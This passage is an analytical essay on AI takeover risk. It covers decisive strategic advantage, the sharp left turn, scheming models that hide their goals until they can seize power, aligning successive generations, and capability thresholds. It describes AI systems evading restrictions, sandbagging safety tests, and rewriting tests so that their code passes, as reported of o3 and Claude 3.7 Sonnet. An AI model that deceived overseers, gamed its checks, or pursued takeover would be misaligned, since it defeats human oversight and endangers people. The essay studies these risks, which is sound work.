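A related objection is that power has to pass through institutions, which change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of its effects more than AI's capabilities do. They reject the view that superintelligence would simply remove these obstacles. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate and highly autonomous species.

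Their view is persuasive about power that people hand over. In Luuk's terms, institutions decide how quickly AIs gain control of budgets, factories and weapons. If a bank takes five years to trust AI with large payments, a more intelligent model won't necessarily shorten the wait. But competition encourages companies to drop approvals, which take time and money, because a company without them can move faster than its rivals.

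The argument is less persuasive about power that an AI takes without permission. An AI that breaks into a server doesn't have to wait for the server's owner to adopt new technology. Slow institutions may also be slow to defend themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the events of the last century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a far riskier course if they had had to decide within a day. If technology sped up but people didn't, it would be as if everyone were awake for less than two hours a day.

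Kapoor and colleagues want societies to become more resilient and call this the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better backups, stronger computer security and faster emergency procedures would all raise the level of capability an AI would need to take over. Whether they raise it fast enough depends on how quickly institutions reform compared with how quickly AI improves.

### Can gradual progress give one side a decisive lead?

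Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a single AI project could dominate the rest even if progress is gradual. He accepts Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still estimates at least a 30% chance that one project will be able to take over the world. Many others who expect gradual progress conclude that no project could dominate, because others would always be close behind.

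Kokotajlo starts from military history, where the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after the introduction of iron-hulled steamships. On a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, Kokotajlo puts Germany in 1939 about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, which would give it roughly a 90% chance of winning a war between them. So a lead of 30 years was probably decisive in the industrial era, though no country ever had one. If progress is 10 times as fast, a lead of 3 years should be enough, and at 100 times, about four months should be.

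Leads of that size are common. Bostrom lists six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite. The loser was at least four months behind in five of the six, and at least three years behind in three of those five.

A project could keep its lead without inventing more than everyone else combined. It could use all published discoveries and keep its own secret, so it would know more than any rival. Kokotajlo thinks a few companies could live on investors' money for years while keeping their discoveries secret, and points out that the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States despite having spies in the American project. Rivals could form a coalition to share their discoveries, but Kokotajlo expects that to be difficult, and adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project with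 a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a key part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with one measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, so they are a year behind. If progress becomes ten times as fast, its rivals discover 1,000 ideas a year and can catch up in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the company would need to build up 1,000 secret ideas, which is very hard if most of its progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use.

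The review concludes that leads tend to shrink automatically as progress speeds up, unless the leader produces a large share of that progress. If every project kept all its ideas secret, a lead would stay the same length in time, like the gap between two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. Kokotajlo guesses that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Using AI to do AI research could make this concentration of research more likely, because a company whose AIs make most of its discoveries depends less on published work.

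The lead an AI needs also depends on how it tries to gain power. According to the review, Christiano accepts that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo instead imagines a company, perhaps already under its AIs' control, gaining influence over its own government through lobbying, activism and some deception. That would require a much smaller advantage than defeating an army. A commenter suggests that an AI controlling more than half of the world's economic output could probably win by force alone, which would put an upper limit on the advantage needed. Nobody in the discussion could offer a convincing lower limit.

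## Does the danger depend on a sudden jump?

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) started a dispute over whether the case for AI risk needs a threshold. Its thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Several reviewers objected that this follows only if there is a sharp break between today's AI and superintelligence. Collier (2025) argues in *More Was Possible* that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one try at making such an AI safe. Barak (2025), who works on AI safety at OpenAI, agrees in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* and expects AI to overtake people at different skills at different times, with no single moment dividing "before" from "after".

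Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* they say that thresholds affect how soon people must act, since waiting until AI is slightly better than humans at everything may leave little time. But they think a superintelligence that arrived slowly would be just as deadly.

Part of the dispute concerns how to read the story in the middle of the book. A company runs its new AI, Sable, for 16 hours on a huge number of chips, using a new method that makes it smarter the more chips it has. Overnight, Sable works out how to get around its restrictions. Scott Alexander complains in *Book Review* (2025) that the new method is an extra assumption, which turns a story about many slowly improving AIs into one about a single AI that suddenly becomes dangerous. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of the authors, answers in *A reply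 to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that they modelled the 16-hour run on a real test of OpenAI's o3, and that Sable gets stuck at around the human level.

### No second chance

Christiano separates two claims about *alignment* (making an AI's goals match what people want) that he thinks Yudkowsky often treats as one. The first is that alignment has to work the first time that failure would be fatal. The second is that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* reproduces the passage where he says this, which the philosopher William MacAskill quotes in a review of the book.

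There could be no second chance even if all of an AI's abilities improved smoothly, because only its power to take over needs to have a threshold. Bensinger compares this to a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup to succeed. Tests of the general's loyalty before that day can't reliably show what he will do after it, because a disloyal general has no reason to attempt a coup that would fail.

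A commenter on Barak's review gives a numerical example of this. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try once it reaches 23%. Everything looks fine through day 22. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18, when its true chance is 18%. The company would then probably survive and learn something. But the company doesn't know how high a chance the AI will wait for, and if the AI waits until it thinks it has a 99% chance, the same trick leads it to try when its true chance is 94%.

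In a comment on Max Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Collier replies that no particular IQ makes an AI able to take over the world. This is true, but only because the threshold depends on how strong the opposition is. Another commenter on the same post objects that there may never be one critical AI. If parents could genetically engineer their children, each generation might be more capable than the last and gradually come to run companies and governments, without any single "superhuman" seizing power. AIs could gain control in the same way, and people could correct the faults of each release in the next.

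That would remove the need to get any one release right, but people could still lose control for good, and they might not notice when it happens. A reply to this comment gives an example of how options can disappear. Some people now oppose a ban on AI development because so much of the stock market depends on AI, which was not true five years earlier.

Having no second chance doesn't make failure likely. The danger depends mostly on how much people can learn before the first attempt. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after earlier missions had rehearsed almost everything except the landing. The first attempt also doesn't have to be perfect. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful and useful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

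### The sharp left turn

Harms and Bensinger say the book calls current alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people detect late. Everything they know about spacecraft helps, but they get only one shot at deflecting it. MacAskill responds by asking how anyone can be so confident that the work will fall short, even with extra time and help from AIs about as capable as people. To be nearly certain of failure, one needs a reason to think that most of what people learn from weaker AIs will stop applying.

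Soares gave such a reason in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, which named the "sharp left turn". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point an AI becomes good enough at thinking in general to master many new fields, such as physics, biology and psychology, within a short time.
2. Its skills carry over to new fields because the world corrects mistaken beliefs everywhere. A badly designed bridge falls down, whoever designed it and for whatever purpose.
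3. Nothing in the world corrects its goals in the same way. An AI with the wrong goals can still build excellent bridges.
4. So the AI's abilities spread to situations that its safety training never covered, and its good behaviour doesn't spread with them.

Human evolution is the main example. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving children, but it worked through desires for things like sex, food and status. Those desires led to children in the world where they evolved. Once people were clever enough to invent contraception, they could satisfy the desires without having children, although the desires had hardly changed.

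This would make earlier practice a poor guide, because the AI would think and act differently after the turn. The scenario requires much more than a threshold in takeover potential, and its weakest part is the suddenness in step 1. Some gains in frontier models came with a new training method, but they arrived over several models. Pope's argument about why human progress sped up also makes evolution a doubtful precedent for how fast the turn would happen.

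The asymmetry between skills and goals is more plausible, and reasoning models provide a small test of it. Commenters on Harms's post mention that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated at programming, for example by rewriting the tests their code had to pass. A new kind of training had made the models more capable, and existing safety methods didn't prevent the cheating. According to one commenter, the companies knew about the problem but couldn't fix it before release. But people could see the cheating, and later models did it less. So new abilities can bring new failures, and at least some of them show up while still harmless.

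### Would weaker models show the problem?

Buck Shlegeris, who studies how to use AIs safely when they might be untrustworthy, turned this into an objection during a debate with Yudkowsky, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*. He argued that if progress were gradual, researchers who looked hard enough should find the relevant problems in slightly weaker models. Yudkowsky's position therefore requires some crucial problem that weaker models don't have, not just one that the strongest model would be able to act on.

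The objection works well for faults that an AI has no reason to hide, such as misunderstanding instructions, but less well for *scheming*, which means pretending to share people's goals while secretly pursuing others. Ryan Greenblatt describes a difficult case in the comments on Barak's review. Suppose AIs above some level of ability, X, can hide their scheming reliably, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can catch and study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. Schemers that are bad at hiding may also differ in important ways from those that are good at it. In this case, an AI's abilities rise smoothly, but its visible behaviour changes at X.

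Barak considers such a long deception very unlikely. The AIs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other things, and several generations of them would have to wait for a later one to act. Having many copies makes this harder. If 1,000 copies each had an independent 1% chance of giving themselves away, the chance that none of them did would be about 0.004%. But copies of one model think alike, so they might all avoid the same mistakes. Companies would also have to recognise the warnings. Barak concedes that people might explain away a series of growing failures, and so miss many chances to fix the problem.

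An AI too weak to take over may have no reason to think about it. Harms points out that the first AI capable of taking over might also be the first to put much effort into scheming. Researchers can partly test for this by making a weak AI believe that it has an opportunity to seize power. The test becomes less reliable as AIs get better at telling tests from real opportunities.

### Each generation helps align the next

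In MacAskill's alternative to the sharp left turn, people align a series of increasingly capable AIs, so they don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They first align an AI slightly below the human level, then use its help to align one at the human level, then use both to align one slightly above, and so on. Each step provides a vast amount of AI labour for safety research and a closer look at what the next systems will be like. This is the strongest reply to the claim that people get no useful practice, because the practice continues up to the last step before AIs become dangerous.

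Barak gives a version of this in response to an analogy in the book, in which a colleague called Bob is tested as the mock dictator of a town and then made the real dictator of a country. Barak says that in reality there would be many Bobs. They would start as interns and then become managers, mayors of towns and governors of provinces, and people would see how they used real power at each stage.

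The longer the chain of AI generations, the more likely it is that at least one won't be aligned well enough. Suppose it takes ten generations to reach superintelligence, and each has an independent 95% chance of being aligned well enough. The chance that all ten are is about 60%. If people catch and repair four out of five failures, each generation's chance rises to 99% and the chance for all ten to about 90%. So the plan depends heavily on catching failures. A failure that nobody catches could also spread, because a scheming AI would help train its successor.

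Bensinger doubts that any AI could do the alignment work. To make real progress, it would need a deep understanding of how minds work, and an AI clever enough for that would probably also notice that its own goals differ from ours. His argument depends on the two abilities arriving together. An AI can be excellent at mathematics or at finding flaws in code without being good at long-term strategy, and people can check some of its work. But they can't easily check a new theory of how minds form goals, and AI has recently improved least at work that needs this kind of judgment.

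Speed is a bigger problem. MacAskill's best guess, in a comment on Bensinger's post, is that fully automated AI research would deliver three to five years of progress in one year, with a 10–20% chance of a much larger explosion. If new models now come every six months, they would come about every six weeks at four times the pace, and a six-month study of one model's failures would end with that model four generations out of date. AI labour could shorten the study, but only if people trusted the AIs enough to rely on them. One commenter on Shlegeris's *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) calls the plan "only moderately crazy" and compares it to going from alchemy to a successful first Moon landing in about three years.

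Nobody can count on gradual progress either. Even Christiano, the best-known advocate of the gradual view, thinks a fast takeoff is possible. Bensinger points out that Christiano lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, after saying in 2022 that losing it might raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff to 50%. MacAskill thinks the risk of an AI takeover is serious and doesn't rely on the chain alone. He wants ways to slow an intelligence explosion and favours many partial measures over a single global ban.

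Shlegeris has some sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But by the time superintelligence arrives, people may have spent years working with powerful AIs and dealing with their failures. To complete their argument, the book's authors need to show that these differences won't matter, and Shlegeris thinks they hardly try. By the end of their exchange under Harms's post, Collier and Harms nearly agreed that the argument is incomplete. Collier said that without a radical break the case might be plausible but couldn't be certain, and Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone.

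AIs could be dangerous without a sudden jump in how they think, but disaster is nearly certain only if something like that jump happens. A threshold in takeover potential is enough to make a mistake irreversible. Developing AIs over successive generations can greatly reduce the chance of that mistake if failures are visible and people have time to study them. It protects much less against AIs that hide their goals well or improve faster than people can investigate them.

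### Could a safety test see it coming?

Companies try to detect dangerous abilities with safety frameworks. Under such a framework, a company names a dangerous ability, tests new models for it, and commits to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a stated level. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

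Testers often can't tell whether a model has reached such a level. A commenter on Barak's review collects 2025 statements in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each said they were unsure whether a leading model had done so. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its model had reached "High", but described it as "on the cusp". Anthropic had not determined whether its model needed the stricter safeguards, but applied them as a precaution.

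Anthropic's framework sets a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports Anthropic's judgment that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that testing models against such thresholds would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

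A safety margin protects only against steps smaller than the margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 80, and a company sets its alarm at 65. If successive models score 50, 60, 70 and 80, the alarm goes off one generation early. If scores go from 60 straight to 85, it goes off only when the dangerous model already exists. Testers also can't safely ask a model to invent a new weapon from start to finish, so they test parts of the task. A model might do well on nearly all the parts and still be of little use until it masters the last one. Researchers can sometimes forecast when a skill will appear, but so far only for skills they already understand well.

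If a company discovers late that its model could help someone make biological weapons, it may still have time to prevent harm. The main risk comes from outsiders misusing the model, and the company can withhold it from them until testing is finished. A model capable of taking over, however, might act while the company is still training it or using it internally, and it might deliberately do badly on the tests. A company worried about takeover therefore has to test during training, limit what an untested model can access, and allow for the possibility that a low score is deliberate.

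Critics have also asked what result would make companies stop. Bensinger wants advocates of the chain to say what would convince them that it was failing, how early they would expect to find out, and how long governments would then have to respond. In the discussion of Barak's review, one commenter suggests that before building a stronger model, companies should get the failure rate of existing models close to zero on safety tests that those models are capable of passing. Companies could check this now, and it would show whether they can fix the failures they already see, though not how an AI would behave once it was able to take over.
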